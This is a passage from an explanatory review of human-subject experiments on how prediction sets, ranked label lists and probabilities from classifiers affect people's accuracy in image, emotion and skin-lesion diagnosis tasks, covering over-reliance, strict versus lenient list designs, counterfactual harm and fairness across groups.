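Sets of labels helped people with only one of the two groups of hard corrupted images. In the group with shorter sets, people were right only 24% of the time without help, and sets of about 30 labels nearly doubled that. In the group with longer sets, people were right 52% of the time without help, and sets of about 91 labels made no difference. Lists of ten labels cut accuracy in this second group to 30%, because only one in five of those lists contained the correct answer.

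This looks like over-reliance, and the way people searched for labels supports that reading. Everyone could search a tree of all 1,000 labels and choose any of them. About 60% of those who saw only the top answer reported using the tree to find a better match, compared with about a quarter of those who saw lists. On the corrupted images, 48% of people shown sets, 25% of people shown ten labels and 3% of people shown only the top answer took all their answers from the display. Reviewers can reject a single wrong name fairly easily and then have to look elsewhere, whereas a list of ten wrong names probably includes the name of something that resembles the blurred object.

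Even when people choose the wrong label, a list can help them choose one closer to the correct label. The researchers measured this by counting the steps between the two in the tree of labels, where two breeds of dog are closer together than a dog and a chair. On hard ordinary photographs with shorter sets, the typical distance was 2.4 steps without help, 1.8 with the top answer or ten labels, and 1.5 with a set.

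The sets for corrupted images contained the correct label for 95% of the images that participants saw, which is better than a designer should expect in practice. When the researchers applied the same corruptions to 25,000 photographs, the share of sets containing the correct label ranged from 91% for one kind of blur to 72% for another. Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether large sets would remain useful if they contained the correct label less often, and the results for ten labels are a reason to doubt that they would.

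### Short lists and few labels

Cresswell and colleagues found a clearer benefit in their 2024 experiment, which used much shorter lists. Their 450 participants, also from Prolific, each did one of the three tasks introduced earlier (labelling objects, emotions or names). The same CLIP and RoBERTa models made the predictions. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw top-3 lists, and 50 saw RAPS sets with about the same coverage as the lists. Participants practised on 20 cases, then labelled 50 more, or 100 in the object task, where each photograph was visible for only 0.22 seconds. They saw the correct answer after every response.

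The researchers reported the differences as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group:

| Comparison of accuracy | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 list over no help | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction set over no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prediction set over top-3 list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Only the effect for objects (d = 0.3) could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.1). In the emotion task, where d was 0.4, people averaged 59.1% accuracy with sets and 55.4% with top-3 lists.

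People did worse with the top-3 lists than with the sets, even though the lists contained the correct emotion slightly more often. In at least 39% of cases (coverage minus accuracy), the correct emotion was on the top-3 list but the participant chose a different one. For sets, the share was at least 33%. Some of those choices were probably reasonable. For the Reddit comment "You're right, it's relatable. Hope everything's OK for you", the set contained admiration, approval and optimism. Optimism was marked correct, but a thoughtful reader could easily choose approval.

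On two of the three tasks, participants would have done better by copying the classifier. The emotion model alone was right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more than people with sets. The model for names was right 91.1% of the time and was also more accurate than all three groups. On the object task, all three groups, including the people who had no help, were more accurate than the model, which was right 83.3% of the time.

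However, people with sets sometimes beat both the CLIP model and the unaided group on objects the model recognised better than people did, such as backpacks and candles. The model was poor at recognising a few other kinds of object, such as bandages, batteries and buckets, and its sets tended to make people less accurate on these than they were unaided.

This experiment can't show whether a list is better than one answer, because no group saw the top answer by itself. For emotions, the formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate. It predicts an accuracy of 55.4% with top-3 lists if a person recognises the correct label in 38% of cases and otherwise guesses from the list. That person would need to recognise it in 57% of cases before the list was better than accepting the top answer every time. Real people don't accept every top answer, so the comparison would need its own experiment.

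### Is the benefit from the alternatives or from the uncertainty?

Cresswell and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of seeing alternatives from that of seeing uncertainty. The gain from top-3 lists over no help measures the effect of seeing a few likely labels. They attribute the further gain from sets to the sets' shorter average length and to the uncertainty that a set's length conveys.

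The advantage of sets may also come partly from the top-3 lists hiding the ranking. The display gave no scores and didn't rank the labels, so people with a top-3 list couldn't tell which label was the classifier's top answer, while people with a one-label set could. A ranked top-3 list might do better than the one in this experiment.

Two follow-up runs with 150 new people make this more plausible. In the first, the researchers kept the emotion model but tuned the RAPS method less carefully, which raised the average set size from 2.49 labels to 2.77. People's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. They were about as accurate as before on sets of any given length, but fewer sets had a single label, and people did best on those.

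The second run replaced the object classifier with a weaker version of CLIP that was right 61.1% of the time. The stronger model improved people's accuracy over the weaker one much more with sets than with top-3 lists, although coverage rose by a similar amount for both. The stronger model produced many more one-label sets, while the top-3 lists always had three labels, however confident the model was. The researchers had not planned these comparisons and did not test them for statistical significance. But in all three tasks of the main experiment, sets helped most when they contained one label. Much of the benefit of a variable-length list seems to come from cases where it contains a single answer.

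There is less evidence that people used a list's length as a warning. The display stated the coverage, for example "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of". The stated coverage was 94% for objects, 92% for emotions and 98% for names, and people with sets chose a listed label about that often (95%, 92% and 99% of the time). People with top-3 lists did so 97%, 94% and 99% of the time. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that variable length may help people judge when to trust a list, but the two groups differed by two points at most, and a longer list is more likely to include whatever label a person would have chosen anyway.

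A cleaner test would show all reviewers the same ranked top-3 list and tell only half of them how many labels were in the classifier's prediction set. Any difference in accuracy between the two groups would then come from the information about uncertainty.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues has the opposite problem, because the top answer and ten-label list came with probabilities while the sets were only ranked. On easy corrupted images, the shorter sets averaged only five labels, but people still did worse with sets than with ten labels and their probabilities. The researchers think the probabilities may have helped people find the right label. On hard corrupted images, the sets contained the correct label far more often than the ten-label lists did, which probably explains the sets' advantage there better than any signal of uncertainty does.

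### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Objects, emotions and names (450 people) | ImageNet photographs (600 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels to choose from | 10 or 20, all on screen | 1,000, in a searchable tree |
| Displays compared with sets | No help, top 3 | No help, top answer, top 10 |
| Average labels in a set | 1.7 to 2.5, depending on the task | 2.6 to 90.8, depending on the image group |
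| Order of the listed labels | Unrelated to score | Highest score first |
| Probability of each label | Never shown | Shown for the top answer and top 10, not for sets |
| Coverage of sets and fixed lists | Nearly equal | Up to 70 points apart |
| Choice of cases | Random draws from the test data | 80 images chosen by difficulty and set length, half of them corrupted |

Set length explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Cresswell and colleagues' sets were on average shorter than the fixed lists they were compared with, while Zhang and colleagues' sets were often several times longer. When Zhang and colleagues' sets were fairly short, at about eight labels, and the image was hard, people did better with the set than with the top answer. They probably also did better than with a fixed list of ten labels, although the margins of error for the set and the ten-label list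 overlap.

The number of possible labels also affects how a list helps. An unaided person with 20 labels on screen only has to pick one, but with 1,000 possible labels they may know roughly what the object is without knowing what ImageNet calls it. Any prediction then gives them label names to work with. This could be why a list of 30 labels was so useful on blurred images, while an extra label or two on a list of emotions did harm.

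Both research teams recruited members of the general public, and better classifiers than the ones they used are now available. A better classifier would produce more one-label sets, so the choice of display should matter less often. A specialist who can recognise the correct label on sight should gain more from a longer list than these participants did.

### Liking the list is not the same as using it well

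*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) reports an earlier and much smaller experiment that directly compared a top answer with a prediction set. Thirty people labelled the same 18 small photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 labels. Half saw the top answer of a classifier that was right about 65% of the time, and half saw a RAPS set with a 90% coverage target. Both groups were right 76% of the time, but on a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw sets rated the model as more trustworthy (8.0 compared with 5.9) and its predictions as more useful (6.9 compared with 5.4).

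According to the paper's abstract, sets improve the team's performance over the top answer alone, but the paper's accuracy figures show no improvement. The images even favoured the sets, since the researchers picked six of the 18 because the top answer was wrong and the set contained the correct label. But an experiment with only 15 people per group will usually miss any difference smaller than about one standard deviation, which is larger than any advantage of sets over top-3 lists in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues. The result neither supports a gain in accuracy nor rules out a moderate one. The rise in trust is much clearer, and it is worrying because the group's accuracy did not improve.

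Zhang and colleagues measured how much participants valued their display by asking them, at the end, what they would pay to have it for another 16 images. Participants earned $0.25 for each correct label.

| Display | Average offer | Extra earnings compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer | $1.70 | $0.86 |
| Ten labels | $1.84 | $0.88 |
| Prediction set | $1.78 | $0.98 |

People offered about twice what each display was worth to them. Their offers differed little between displays, and the highest was for the display with ten labels, which had reduced accuracy the most on the hardest images. A hospital that chooses a display by asking its staff which one they like could easily pick the wrong one.

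Lists didn't reliably save time either. In the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, people with sets were clearly faster at labelling names than people with top-3 lists or no help (d = 0.9 in both comparisons). For objects and emotions, the differences were small enough to be chance, and people with no help were quickest in the emotion task. All groups slowed down on cases for which the classifier produced longer sets, even those who never saw the sets, so the same cases seem to be hard for both people and the classifier. The largest time savings came from one-label sets. In the ImageNet experiment, people with ten labels or a set took slightly longer than the others.

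### Wrong labels attract choices

Babbar and colleagues ran a second experiment that shows how extra wrong labels in a set can affect people's answers. Sixty people labelled 15 photographs. Half saw ordinary RAPS sets, and half saw sets from a classifier trained to leave some images to the human, which made its remaining sets smaller. The researchers chose 12 of the photographs so that both groups' sets contained the correct label but the second group's set was shorter. Accuracy on these was 88% with the shorter sets and 81% with the longer ones, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). People picked a wrong label from the set in 6% of cases with the shorter sets and 19% with the longer ones.

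For the other three photographs, the ordinary set did not contain the correct label. People who saw those sets chose one of the listed wrong labels 93% of the time. The group that saw no prediction for these images was more accurate, but judging from the overall figures, it was still right only about a quarter to a third of the time. Because there were only three photographs, all hand-picked, the 93% figure can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in practice. But it fits the ImageNet results, where people shown ten mostly wrong labels were less accurate than people given no help.

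### A list can help some groups more than others

A designer can set separate thresholds for groups of people, as for labels, so that coverage is the same for every group. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that equal coverage can make the benefit to each group less equal.

They recruited 600 people for three new tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photograph (20 labels), naming it from a short biography (10 labels), and recognising the emotion in an actor's voice (8 labels). The classifiers, based on CLIP, BERT and wav2vec2, were right 70% to 79% of the time. In each task, 50 people had no help and 150 saw one of three kinds of set of labels, all with a target coverage of 90%. The first kind used a single conformal threshold for everybody, and the second used a separate threshold for each age group or gender. The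 third, called average-k, used a single probability cut-off chosen to give the sets a certain average length.

Sets improved accuracy over no help in most groups, which supports the earlier finding with new people and new tasks. To compare the groups, the researchers used odds ratios. A ratio of 1.37 means that the odds of a correct answer were 37% higher with sets than without, which would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 67%. They then divided the ratio for the group that gained most by the ratio for the group that gained least, so that 1 means equal benefit:

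| Task | Average-k | Single threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from photograph, by age | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from biography, by gender | 1.34 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from voice, by gender | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, separate thresholds led to more unequal benefits than a single threshold. In the photograph task, for example, the classifier was most accurate for younger people and less accurate for older ones. To bring coverage for the harder groups up to 90%, the software has to give them longer lists, while the easier groups get shorter ones. Separate thresholds reduced the largest coverage gap between age groups from 11.4 points to 2.6, but increased the largest gap in average list length from 0.75 labels to 3.16. Participants' odds of being right rose by 37% for photographs of younger people and fell by 9% for photographs of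 older people.

The researchers recommend that designers equalise the length of the lists, or the share of lists with one label, instead of coverage. The evidence for this is suggestive. The 9% fall was small enough to be due to chance. The summary ratio can never be below 1, so random variation pushes it upwards, particularly with four age groups. One result also doesn't fit the recommendation. Average-k sets for the biographies had almost exactly the same average length for women and men, yet the two groups benefited as unequally as they did with separate thresholds.

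Whether equal list lengths or equal coverage is fairer may also depend on the reviewer. Lay participants become less accurate as lists get longer, so equal lengths could be fairer to the people whose cases they label. Equal coverage would be fairer with a reviewer who almost always recognises the correct label, because that reviewer loses little accuracy when the list is longer but a lot when the correct label is missing.

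## Should the reviewer be free to choose a label outside the list?

The experiments in the previous section used the lenient design, in which people who saw a prediction set could still choose a label outside it. In the strict design, the software accepts only labels in the set. The largest experiment to compare the two designs found that people labelled more accurately under the strict one. But the strict design also makes some reviewers get cases wrong that they would have got right on their own.

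### The arithmetic of a strict list

If every set has at least one label, a reviewer under the strict design can be right only when the set contains the correct one. Their accuracy is therefore

$$\text{accuracy} = C \times A,$$

where C is the coverage and A is the reviewer's accuracy in the cases whose set contains the correct label. With a coverage of 0.95 and an A of 0.90, the result is 0.855. If the same reviewer is right in 80% of cases unaided, the strict list adds 5.5 percentage points.

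Now suppose that the reviewer, working alone, would have been right in half of the cases where the set leaves out the correct label. For every 1,000 cases, the results are:

| | Cases | Right unaided | Right with a strict list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label in the set | 950 | 775 | 855 |
| Correct label missing | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 855 |

The strict list adds 80 correct answers in the first row and removes 25 in the second. The reviewer would have labeled those 25 cases, or 2.5% of the total, correctly without the list.

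With a lenient list, reviewers might get those cases right. But it also lets them choose a label outside a set that contains the correct one, and there are 19 such sets for every one that doesn't. The strict design would still do better if reviewers got all 25 cases right but lost more than 25 of the 855 correct answers this way. Their accuracy in the first row would only have to fall from 90% to below 87.4%.

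### Strict and lenient lists in an experiment

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared the designs in an experiment with 2,751 people recruited through Prolific, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs. There were 16 possible labels, such as chair, knife, truck and bear. With visual noise added to make the photographs harder to label, people working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier, a version of the 2015 network VGG-19, was right 84.8% of the time.

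Under the strict design, people answered a multiple-choice question that listed only the labels in the set. Under the lenient design, they also had an "Other" option, which let them pick any remaining label. If the set was empty, people in both designs could choose any of the 16 labels. The researchers collected answers for every set that their classifier and calibration photographs could produce, so they could compare the designs at many levels of coverage.

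People were more accurate with the strict design at every coverage level that was a serious candidate for use. The paper plots the two accuracies as curves but gives no figure for the gap, so the size of the difference is less clear than its direction.

The researchers explain the result by comparing two counts from the lenient design. The number of times people found the correct label outside the set was always smaller than the number of times they answered wrongly although the set contained the correct label. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the second count includes wrong labels picked from the set, a mistake people could also make under the strict design. A better explanation would use the number of times people chose a label outside a set that contained the correct one. The first count is still informative, and it fits the earlier experiments with free choice, in which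 people mostly chose from the list even when all its labels were wrong.

The participants, whom the paper calls experts, were members of the public naming everyday things, and they saw nothing beyond the classifier's input. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez say that trials with professionals such as doctors are still needed.

### How the system learns the best length

A strict list should be whatever length makes people most accurate, even if its coverage differs from a conventional target such as 95%. Longer lists raise C but usually lower A. With 120 calibration photographs there are only 120 different thresholds, but testing each one on enough people would take a long time.

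Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options and learns how good each is from the results. Their method takes advantage of the fact that the sets for one photograph are nested, so that each longer set contains all the shorter ones:

1. Take the middle threshold of those that have no result yet in this round, and show a person the set it produces.
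2. If the person is right, count a success for every shorter set that contains the correct label and a failure for every shorter set that doesn't.
3. If the person is wrong and the correct label was in the set, count a failure for every longer set. If the correct label was missing, count a failure for every shorter set.
4. Continue with new photographs until every threshold has a result. Then drop any threshold that is clearly worse than another, and start the next round.

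Each answer settles at least about half of the remaining thresholds, so a round takes about seven answers instead of 120. The researchers measure regret, which is the number of correct answers lost by not using the best threshold from the start. With m thresholds, t answers so far and T planned in total, an ordinary bandit method has an expected regret of order $\sqrt{m\,t \log T}$. The researchers' method reduces this to $\sqrt{t \log m \log T}$, which replaces the factor m under the square root, here 120, with log m, about 5.

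In the experiment, people were more accurate with the thresholds this method found than with the one chosen by an earlier method, which relied on an assumed formula for how people choose. However, the new method requires the correct label after each answer, which is easy to get with a benchmark but slow in a clinic that has to wait for pathology reports.

### What the data can and cannot verify

The method assumes that if a person picks the correct label from a set, they would also have picked it on the same occasion from any smaller set that still contained it. This assumption is called counterfactual monotonicity.

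A weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, is that for any given image, people are on average at least as likely to be right with a smaller set as with a larger one, provided both contain the correct label. Researchers can test this by showing sets of different sizes to different people. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez did so and found that people were more accurate with smaller sets, except on very easy photographs. They had too few answers to test individual photographs and tested groups of similar difficulty instead, so their evidence supports a somewhat weaker claim than the assumption makes.

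No experiment can verify counterfactual monotonicity. Suppose 60 of 100 people recognise a cat when choosing from all 16 labels, and 70 of 100 similar people do so when choosing from four. The shorter list might help ten people and mislead nobody, or it might help 25 and mislead 15, who needed to see "dog" on the list before they noticed the difference. Either explanation fits the results. Testing the same people twice wouldn't show which is right, because the first attempt could affect the second.

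The researchers also checked how much the method depends on the assumption. They shuffled the recorded successes and failures among the sets that contained the correct label, which removed any advantage of smaller sets. Even when they did this for every photograph, one version of the method chose a threshold that gave accuracy only 3.8% below the best available. So the assumption matters little for choosing a threshold but a great deal for estimating how many people a strict list misleads.

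### Putting a limit on harm

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) says that a strict list causes counterfactual harm when a reviewer who was right alone would have been wrong with the list. Its method uses answers people gave without help to estimate how often this would happen, so nobody has to use the system first.

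Working alone amounts to choosing from the full list of labels. Under counterfactual monotonicity, a reviewer who is right alone would therefore also be right with any shorter set that contains the correct label. Harm can then occur only when the set leaves that label out, which gives 25 harmed cases in the example of 1,000.

If only interventional monotonicity holds, the data limit the harm to a range, from 2.5% to 20% of cases. The 25 cases are now the minimum. In the 950 cases where the set contains the correct label, the list may mislead some reviewers who were right without it. But it must help at least as many others, because average accuracy in these cases cannot fall. It can help only in the 175 of them where the reviewer was wrong without it, so it can harm at most 175. Adding the 25 gives a maximum of 200.

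A trial of the strict design would narrow this range. In the example, reviewers with the list gave wrong answers in 95 of the 950 cases, so the list could have misled them in at most 95. That lowers the maximum to 120 cases, or 12%, but this figure is available only after people have used the system.

To keep harm below a chosen limit, Straitouri and colleagues adapt a method called conformal risk control. Suppose a hospital wants harm in no more than 1% of cases and has 499 cases that reviewers labelled alone. For each threshold, the software counts the cases in which the reviewer was right and the set leaves out the correct label. It then uses the shortest sets that satisfy

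$$\frac{\text{count} + 1}{499 + 1} \le 0.01,$$

which allows a count of at most four. This keeps expected harm within the limit if counterfactual monotonicity holds. If only interventional monotonicity holds, the hospital must also limit the cases in which the reviewer was wrong alone and the set contains the correct label. That requires shorter sets, while the first condition requires longer ones, and there may be no threshold that meets both.

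The researchers tested the method on noisy photographs from the same collection, using five classifiers, 32,431 answers that 145 people had given alone, and the answers from the 2023 experiment. They assumed counterfactual monotonicity. Every threshold that shortened the lists caused some harm, and the threshold with the highest accuracy caused more than a 1% limit would allow. A designer therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up to avoid misleading reviewers who would have been right on their own. The calculation also counts all errors equally, so a missed melanoma counts the same as an unnecessary biopsy.

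### The most accurate list may omit the top answer

Conformal prediction selects labels by the classifier's scores and ignores which labels a particular reviewer confuses. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can matter with an invented case with three possible labels, X, Y and Z. A perfectly calibrated classifier gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. When the correct label is X, an expert guesses among all three. When it is Y or Z, the expert chooses correctly 60% of the time and otherwise chooses X. If the list omits some labels, the expert's chances of choosing the others rise in proportion.

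| Strict list | Coverage | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 40% |
| X, Y | 75% | 41% |
| X, Y, Z | 100% | 49% |
| Y, Z | 60% | 60% |

A conformal method that follows the classifier's ranking can produce only the first three lists. The best list leaves out X, the top answer, because X distracts the expert from Y and Z. But the expert is then certain to be wrong whenever the correct label is X. Working alone, they would have been right in a third of those cases, so the list that raises accuracy from 49% to 60% also harms 13% of cases. It would be hard to justify a medical tool that hid the most likely diagnosis because doctors chose it too often.

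De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time as the number of labels grows. They propose a greedy method that considers the top one, two, three and more labels in turn. Each time, it builds a list by repeatedly adding the label that most improves the expert's estimated accuracy, and it keeps the best list found. The estimate comes from a table of how often the expert confuses each pair of labels.

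In simulations based on real people's mistakes, the greedy method's sets were only slightly better than the best conformal sets. With the noise level used in the 2023 experiment, the simulated person was right 77.1% of the time alone, 91.9% with the best conformal sets and 92.5% with the greedy method's sets. With the heaviest noise, the figures were 60.3%, 86.0% and 87.4%. No real people used these sets, and the simulated person followed exactly the formula that the greedy method assumes. Real reviewers will not, so some of the greedy method's advantage could disappear.

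### There is no single right way to use a set

With calibrated probabilities, and nothing else to go on, a reviewer has a clear best strategy, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. A prediction set doesn't show which of its labels are more likely, so Hullman and colleagues argue that its best use is underdefined. They describe several strategies that a reviewer might follow. Here is how four of them apply to the list "nevus, melanoma" with 95% coverage, if the reviewer's starting beliefs match the shares of each label in HAM10000:

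| How the reviewer uses the list | Probability given to melanoma | Label chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Knows how often this list has turned out to mean each label | The past frequency of melanoma | The more frequent one |
| Uses it to check an earlier judgement | 14% | Nevus |
| Treats the listed labels as equally likely and ignores the rest | 50% | Either |
| Guards against the worst listed possibility | Not needed | Melanoma |

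The 14% comes from dividing the 95% between the two listed labels in proportion to how common they are. Hullman and colleagues call this a misunderstanding of how the sets work, since 95% is an average over all cases, but they think people may well reason this way. A reviewer might also consider unlisted labels that resemble the listed ones, or use the list to decide which labels to spend their limited time on. A reviewer who already knew exactly how likely each label was, given the image, would learn nothing from the set.

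Clinicians may also use a set without choosing a label from it. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described checking sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. A strict design that requires one label does not help much with either task.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) considers people who want the best outcome they can count on with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Financial analysts call this measure value at risk. If such a person knows only the set and its coverage, the best rule is to choose the action whose worst result among the listed labels is least bad. No other rule gives a better guarantee across all situations consistent with that coverage.

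In the first section, a needless biopsy has a loss of 1 and a missed melanoma has a loss of 20. If melanoma is on the list, the largest possible loss is 20 from leaving the lesion and 1 from a biopsy. The rule therefore leads to a biopsy whenever melanoma is listed, however low its probability.

Kiyani and colleagues also prove that a suitable set can contain all the information this decision maker needs. If the designer builds the sets around the losses from each action, the rule does as well as the best policy of someone who knows the true probability of every label. A simple cut-off on the classifier's scores may produce different sets. For people who want the lowest average loss, calibrated probabilities are still the right information to show.

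Value at risk ignores how bad the rarest outcomes are, and this weakness matters in medicine. Suppose a lesion has a 3% probability of melanoma, and missing a melanoma has a loss of 200. Leaving the lesion has an expected loss of 6, compared with 0.97 for a biopsy. But someone who applies a 95% guarantee to this lesion alone will leave it, because there is a 97% chance that nothing bad will happen. A hospital using this rule would need a much lower error rate for such cases.

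### When the reviewer knows more than the classifier

The rule for worst-case decisions assumes that the decision maker has no information beyond the set. A doctor usually knows more, for example that the patient has had melanoma before or that an earlier biopsy settled the diagnosis. The stated coverage can then be wrong for that patient. Hullman and colleagues gave a similar warning about calibrated scores.

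The strict design is safest when reviewers have no information that the classifier lacks, but Hullman and colleagues argue that full automation should then give the best decisions, and that an organisation might keep a human only for liability reasons. De Toni and colleagues accept that in most applications the expert may have information the classifier lacks. However, their method describes the expert by average mistakes, so it cannot detect when the expert knows something decisive about one patient.

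The argument for automation is not conclusive, because real classifiers don't use the information they have perfectly. In the simulations by De Toni and colleagues, people's recorded mistakes and the classifier's scores came from the same noisy photographs, yet the simulated person with a conformal set was more accurate than the person or the classifier alone. A reviewer can therefore be useful without having information the classifier lacks, and requiring the reviewer to choose from the list may be a good way to combine their judgment with the classifier's.

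Coverage roughly indicates how strong a reviewer's evidence should be before they choose a label outside the list. If 95% of lists contain the correct label, the odds are 19 to 1 that a given list does. For the label to be more likely missing than listed, the reviewer's extra evidence must be more than 19 times as probable when the label is missing as when it is listed. A second look at the same photograph will rarely provide evidence that strong, but a laboratory result often will. The odds are lower for rare labels and other groups with poor coverage, so weaker evidence is enough.

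Under the strict design, reviewers can't correct a prediction set that leaves out the right answer, which happens in a known share of cases. Supporters' comparison of the design to aircraft systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions is therefore imperfect. A doctor who knows the correct diagnosis is missing would have to record a label they believe is wrong, and would still be responsible for the patient. The person who chose the threshold would share responsibility for the error but might never see the case.

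The same research group has since extended restriction from labels to actions. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) reports that 1,600 people playing a game about containing wildfires made better decisions when an AI system limited which moves they could make. However, a game cannot show what happens when a professional has information that the system lacks.

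A sensible compromise for professionals would be to make the list the default and let the reviewer choose another label after stating something they know that the classifier does not. "The lesion has doubled in size since March" would be a good reason, while "it looks like a melanoma" would send the case to a second reviewer. This would discourage reviewers from leaving the list casually, which may have hurt accuracy in the lenient design, without forcing anyone to sign a diagnosis they know is wrong. The 2023 experiment did not test such a rule, since its lenient design did not require a reason and its participants had no information that the classifier lacked.

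## When do clinicians change their diagnosis after seeing the ranking?

Clinicians who change their diagnosis after seeing a classifier's ranking almost always switch to its top answer. Clinicians switch more often when they are unsure or inexperienced, and when the classifier scores its top answer far above theirs. Most of this evidence comes from one large experiment on skin lesions, where participants could choose any label.

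Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues reported it in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020). They recruited 302 people from 41 countries, including 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. The classifier was a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, which the researchers trained on HAM10000. Participants diagnosed batches of 28 images, four for each of the seven labels. They answered first without help and then with one of four kinds of support:

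| Support | What the participant saw | Effect on accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, all labels | A probability for each of the seven labels | Up 13.3 points | 4.6 seconds |
| Classifier, malignancy | One probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images | The four most similar images from each label's training cases | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
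| Crowd, all labels | The share of 511 earlier human raters who chose each label | Improvement | 4.5 seconds |

Average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when participants saw the classifier's probabilities for all labels. A single malignancy probability could not produce the same gain, because it does not help a doctor tell a melanoma from a basal cell carcinoma. The display of similar images included the same number of examples for every label, so participants had to work out the ranking themselves, and they opened fewer of the images over time. Other ways of showing similar images may work better.

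The crowd's answers also helped, though they didn't come from a classifier. This suggests that showing a number beside every label is useful whatever the number's source. But the experiment can't show how much of the 13.3 points came from the alternatives, because no group saw only the top answer.

Individual participants with support were, on average, about as accurate as the classifier, although the abstract claims that good support makes diagnosis more accurate than either physicians or the AI alone. The classifier's recall, averaged over the seven labels, was 77.7%, so a participant who copied its top answer every time could expect that accuracy on batches with equal numbers of each label. A calculation that averaged the classifier's probabilities with the votes of several people was clearly more accurate than either the people or the classifier. It reached 81.0%, compared with 73.7%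 for the groups of people and 76.9% for the classifier on the same images.

### Few people move to the second label

When participants changed their diagnosis, they almost always switched to the classifier's top answer. When they kept a diagnosis that differed from the top answer, the classifier had usually ranked it second or third.

When the reviewer and the classifier are both wrong at first, the ranking could still lead the reviewer to the correct answer. Tschandl and colleagues found little sign of this, but there can't have been many opportunities. Participants were wrong without help in 36% of cases and the classifier in about 22%, so if these errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 8% of cases. The true share is probably higher, since some lesions are hard for everyone. But in some of those cases both would have picked the same wrong label, and in others the correct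 label would have ranked fourth or lower. So the result does not show that doctors ignore a good second suggestion when they need one.

An experiment that asks for a single diagnosis also misses smaller changes of mind. A doctor who saw "melanoma, 43%" might keep "nevus" as the diagnosis but now consider melanoma the second most likely instead of the fourth. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) could detect such changes because it had eye doctors rank several diagnoses before and after reading a response from AMIE, a medical language model developed at Google. The correct diagnosis moved up the lists of consultants (p = 0.027) and fellows (p = 0.022), but residents' lists showed no statistically significant change (p = 0.414). Residents put the correct diagnosis first in 90% of cases before reading the response and 89% afterwards, and in the first two places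 in 94% of cases before and 96% afterwards. AMIE itself put the correct diagnosis first in 83% of cases and in the first two places in 91%.

These changes are small, and the published accuracy figures don't separate cases where AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first from cases where it ranked it second. The doctors also read a structured response, not just a list, so the reasoning in that response may have influenced their diagnoses.

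*Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence* (2026), a survey of Italian physicians, measured agreement with each diagnosis on ChatGPT's list. For one scenario, the average agreement scores were 4.07 for the first diagnosis, 1.82 for the second and 2.57 for the third. The physicians evidently didn't just follow the order, since they preferred the third diagnosis to the second. But the first diagnosis was correct, so their high agreement with it could reflect their own knowledge.

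Other recent experiments with doctors leave out the ranking. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), 13 ear specialists and residents diagnosed 100 images twice, three months apart, the second time with predictions from five combined networks. They saw disease categories without probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether a second diagnosis almost as probable as the first would have changed their decisions.

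### A small gap is a reason to stay

Participants switched to the classifier's top answer in 685 of 1,313 disagreements (about 52%), according to a figure in the paper by Tschandl and colleagues. The gap between the classifier's score for its top answer and its score for the participant's own diagnosis was larger, on average, when participants switched than when they didn't.

The two invented lesions from the first section show why this is sensible. Suppose a doctor first diagnoses both as melanoma. The top answer for each is "nevus, 46%", but the probability of melanoma is 43% for lesion A and 9% for lesion B. If the probabilities are calibrated and the doctor has no other information, keeping melanoma instead of switching to nevus lowers the chance of being right by 3 percentage points for A and 37 for B. A little extra evidence would justify keeping melanoma for A but not for B. A doctor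 who sees only the top answer can't make this distinction.

Seeing a classifier's alternative answers may lead clinicians to keep their own diagnosis more often than to adopt a new one. A clinician who has diagnosed melanoma has less reason to change that diagnosis if the classifier ranks melanoma a close second.

The accuracy figures suggest that participants kept their own diagnosis in roughly the right cases. A supported participant's accuracy can differ from the classifier's only in cases where the final diagnosis differs from the top answer. The two accuracies were nearly equal, so participants must have been right in those cases about as often as the classifier. Switching in those cases too would have added almost nothing to the 13 points they gained from the switches they did make.

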